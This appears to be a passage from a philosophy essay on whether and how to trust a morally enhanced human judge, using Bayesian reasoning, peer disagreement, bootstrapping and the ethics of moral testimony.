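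An enhanced judge can teach you more about questions you are unsure about. If you had started 60% confident of the claim, Maya's denial would have reduced your confidence in it to about 20%, but your confidence in the enhancement only to 77%.

The calculation assumes that whether the claim is true has no bearing on whether the enhancement worked. This may be false, because people design moral enhancements using their own moral views. Suppose the designers tried to improve Maya's judgement by strengthening her loyalty to her family. The enhancement might then be 80% likely to have worked if your claim is true, but only 20% likely if it is false. In that case, her denial would leave you 82% confident that the claim is true and only 29% confident that the enhancement worked.

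The same calculation can lead people to keep bad opinions. If Maya denied three unrelated claims, and you had been 95% confident of each, your confidence in her enhancement would fall to about 3%. But a slave owner who was equally confident of three mistaken claims would lose just as much confidence in a sound judge who denied them. Your confidence in a claim should therefore reflect how often people are right when they feel as sure as you do. Given how many people have been confidently wrong about slavery, it should probably be below 95% for many moral claims.

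Elga's example of a restaurant bill suggests how much a verdict's strangeness should count against a judge. You and a friend work out how to split the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You can reasonably think your friend is wrong, because beforehand you would have expected any answer that seemed insane to you to be a mistake. But suppose your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has had to concede about half of your past disputes like this. Then you should think your friend is as likely to be right as you are. If you were disagreeing with a much better reasoner, your past disputes might favour them. A ten-year-old may find it absurd that some infinite collections are larger than others, but this is hardly evidence against the mathematician who tells her so.

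### Judges who certify themselves

Maya could try to settle the matter by reviewing her own judgements and reporting that they are excellent. Elga uses an example about colour vision to explain what is wrong with this kind of reassurance. You look at a wall, see red and conclude that the wall is red. You then infer that your vision was correct. After doing this with many walls, you conclude that your vision is reliable. But you have only compared your vision with itself, so you would have reached the same conclusion even if it were terrible. Jonathan Vogel (2000) called this procedure "bootstrapping", and Stewart Cohen (2002) wrote about the problem of "easy knowledge".

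If an implant had corrupted Maya's judgement by dulling her concern for the well off, her own review would not reveal this. She would re-examine her preference for B, find it convincing and count the implant as a success.

Unenhanced people would make the same mistake if they compared their moral opinions with Maya's and automatically put every difference down to brain damage. Suppose, similarly, that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you have no reason to think either of you is better at it. If you were 70% confident of being right every time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that your friend had made most of the mistakes without ever learning who won a race, which Elga thinks is plainly absurd.

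As Street argued, people can't check ordinary moral judgement without using it either. So if this kind of circularity disqualifies enhanced judges, it disqualifies everyone. But someone has recently tampered with Maya's mind, which is a reason to check her judgement in particular. It makes sense to check a clock after dropping it, even though a clock that nobody has dropped may also be wrong. And just as we wouldn't check the clock only against itself, we shouldn't check Maya's judgement only by using her own judgement.

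It is especially hard to find a neutral check on someone who disagrees with you about a great deal. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann thinks Beth is thoughtful and well informed, but wrong about whether humans have souls, how important rights are, and when doctors may withhold treatment from terminally ill infants. So Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Elga thinks that if Ann set all of these questions aside, she would have no definite opinion about how good a moral judge Beth is, because Ann's views about what makes someone a good moral judge are closely tied to her other moral views.

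Schaefer and Savulescu try to avoid this problem with their six capacities. For example, Ann and Beth might agree that a good judge is logical and knows the facts. But Schaefer and Savulescu accept that someone could have all six capacities and still be unreliable, or lack all six and be reliable. They think it is enough in practice that the capacities generally make people more reliable, since whoever picks an ethics committee only has to choose the best available candidates. This is reasonable for a committee, but less reassuring for a judge whose verdicts would overturn much of what everyone else believes.

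### Checks that other people could make

People could start by asking Maya moral questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A sound judge who is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting all ten of ten such questions right, while a judge who answers at random has about a 0.1% chance. If Maya got them all right, someone who was 80% confident that she was a sound judge should become more than 99.9% confident.

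However, a failed enhancement might not make someone answer at random. An implant that dulled Maya's concern for the well off could leave her answers to easy questions unchanged. She would then be as likely as a sound judge to pass the test, so her passing would leave your confidence at 80%. A judge who wanted to deceive people could also pass by telling them what they expected to hear. And if the people of Huck's town had set the questions, a good judge might have failed.

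Disputes that people later settled for themselves would be more informative. If Maya told you that two of your principles conflicted, and you independently found the conflict a month later, you would have reason to trust her logic. If people often rejected her moral verdicts at first but accepted them after years of experience, without her trying to persuade them, that would be some evidence that she had been right before they were. This evidence would take a long time to collect, though, and people can also change their opinions for bad reasons.

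Maya could also explain her reasons. People can often check an argument they could never have invented, as when a student follows the derivation of the mere addition paradox line by line. They would not have to trust Maya about the logic, but they would still have to decide whether to accept her premises, and she might be very good at making them sound attractive. Suppose her arguments would convince you 90% of the time when her conclusion was true and 60% of the time when it was false. If you were undecided beforehand, being convinced should make you only 60% confident that she was right. If she could convince you of a falsehood only 10% of the time, it should make you 90% confident. You could roughly estimate how often she could convince you of a falsehood by asking her to argue for things you knew to be false. You could also ask another enhanced judge to argue against her.

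Other enhanced judges would be even more useful if they reached their verdicts separately. In the next table, every judge you ask denies your claim. Each has had a different enhancement, with an independent 80% chance that it worked.

| Judges who have denied the claim | Your confidence in the claim | Your confidence that any one judge's enhancement worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 76% | 43% |
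| 2 | 33% | 68% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |

After the first denial, the most likely explanation was that your claim was true and the enhancement had corrupted Maya. But it would be quite a coincidence if three separate enhancements had all failed and led to the same answer, so by the third denial it is much more likely that you were wrong. Elga accepts the general point. He thinks that if 99 people you count as your equals have independently reached the opposite conclusion, their opinion should swamp yours.

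The result is very different if the judges have all had the same implant. Suppose the implant either worked in all three or made them all give the same random answer. If all three denied your claim, you would be left 71% confident of it, and your confidence in the implant would fall to 26%.

People could also enhance a judge in small steps and have reviewers at each stage assess the next. A good amateur chess player can usually follow an explanation of why a stronger player's move was clever, while a beginner may not. Similarly, reviewers only slightly behind Maya could question her in detail and pass on what they learned to people further behind, who would be relying on reviewers they could not fully check. Small steps can also hide value drift, so some reviewers should compare each new judge with the original Maya as well as with the previous stage.

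### Taking a moral answer on trust

Suppose Maya passes all of these checks and tells you that B is better than A, and you believe her. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that you would still lack something important, which is an understanding of why B is better. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't *understand* why. If she did, she could explain the reasons in her own words and use them to reach conclusions about similar cases.

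Population ethics shows how much this ability matters. Both the total view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 20 rank B above A. But they differ on how A compares with a third world of 20 people, each with a welfare of 51. Its total welfare is 1,020, so the total view ranks it above A, which has 1,000. The critical-level view subtracts 20 from each person's welfare before adding, which gives 620 for the new world and 800 for A. If all you know is that B is better than A, you can't tell how the new world compares with A, and you would have to ask Maya again.

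Hills also thinks that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Eleanor gives up meat because her friend told her to, which is different from giving it up because of what happens to the animals. Hills concludes that people usually have strong reasons to work out moral questions for themselves, even when someone else is more likely to get the answer right.

Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) asks why it seems odd to believe a purely moral claim only because someone else said so. It seems fine to believe what a chemist tells you about acids without knowing why it is true, or to take a friend's word about how farmers treat their animals. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, it is not obvious why deferring about them should be any stranger than deferring about acids. McGrath therefore thinks moral realists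 need to explain the oddness.

Part of the explanation may be that people have no good way of telling who the moral experts are. If so, deferring to Maya should seem less odd once she has passed some demanding checks. Hills's point about understanding would still apply, and Lange raises a related worry about AI systems. A doctor who always accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered may lose her own skill. If everyone deferred to enhanced judges for a generation, people might lose the ability to notice when a new judge gave bad answers.

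These are good reasons to keep thinking about moral questions, but they are weaker reasons to act on your own answers. Suppose a doctor has to decide tonight whether to switch off a patient's ventilator. She has a 60% chance of deciding correctly, and she could ask a judge who has a 95% chance. If a hundred doctors in her position relied on themselves instead of the judge, about 35 more would make the wrong decision. It would be self-indulgent to accept these mistakes so that the doctors could understand their choices better, because the patients would suffer the harm. The doctors could still think about their cases after following the judge's advice.

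Deferring can also help people understand. Students often accept a theorem on their teacher's word and a year later see why it is true. Eleanor may find it easier to think clearly about animals once she has stopped eating them. If she asked her friend because she was worried about doing wrong, she already had a good motive, even if she didn't yet know the reasons.

The case for deferring to enhanced judgement is strongest where ordinary people could never understand the answer. If ranking populations correctly requires a concept that no ordinary human can grasp, a government that refuses to defer gains no understanding and is more likely to choose the wrong policy. That policy may affect people who have not been born yet.
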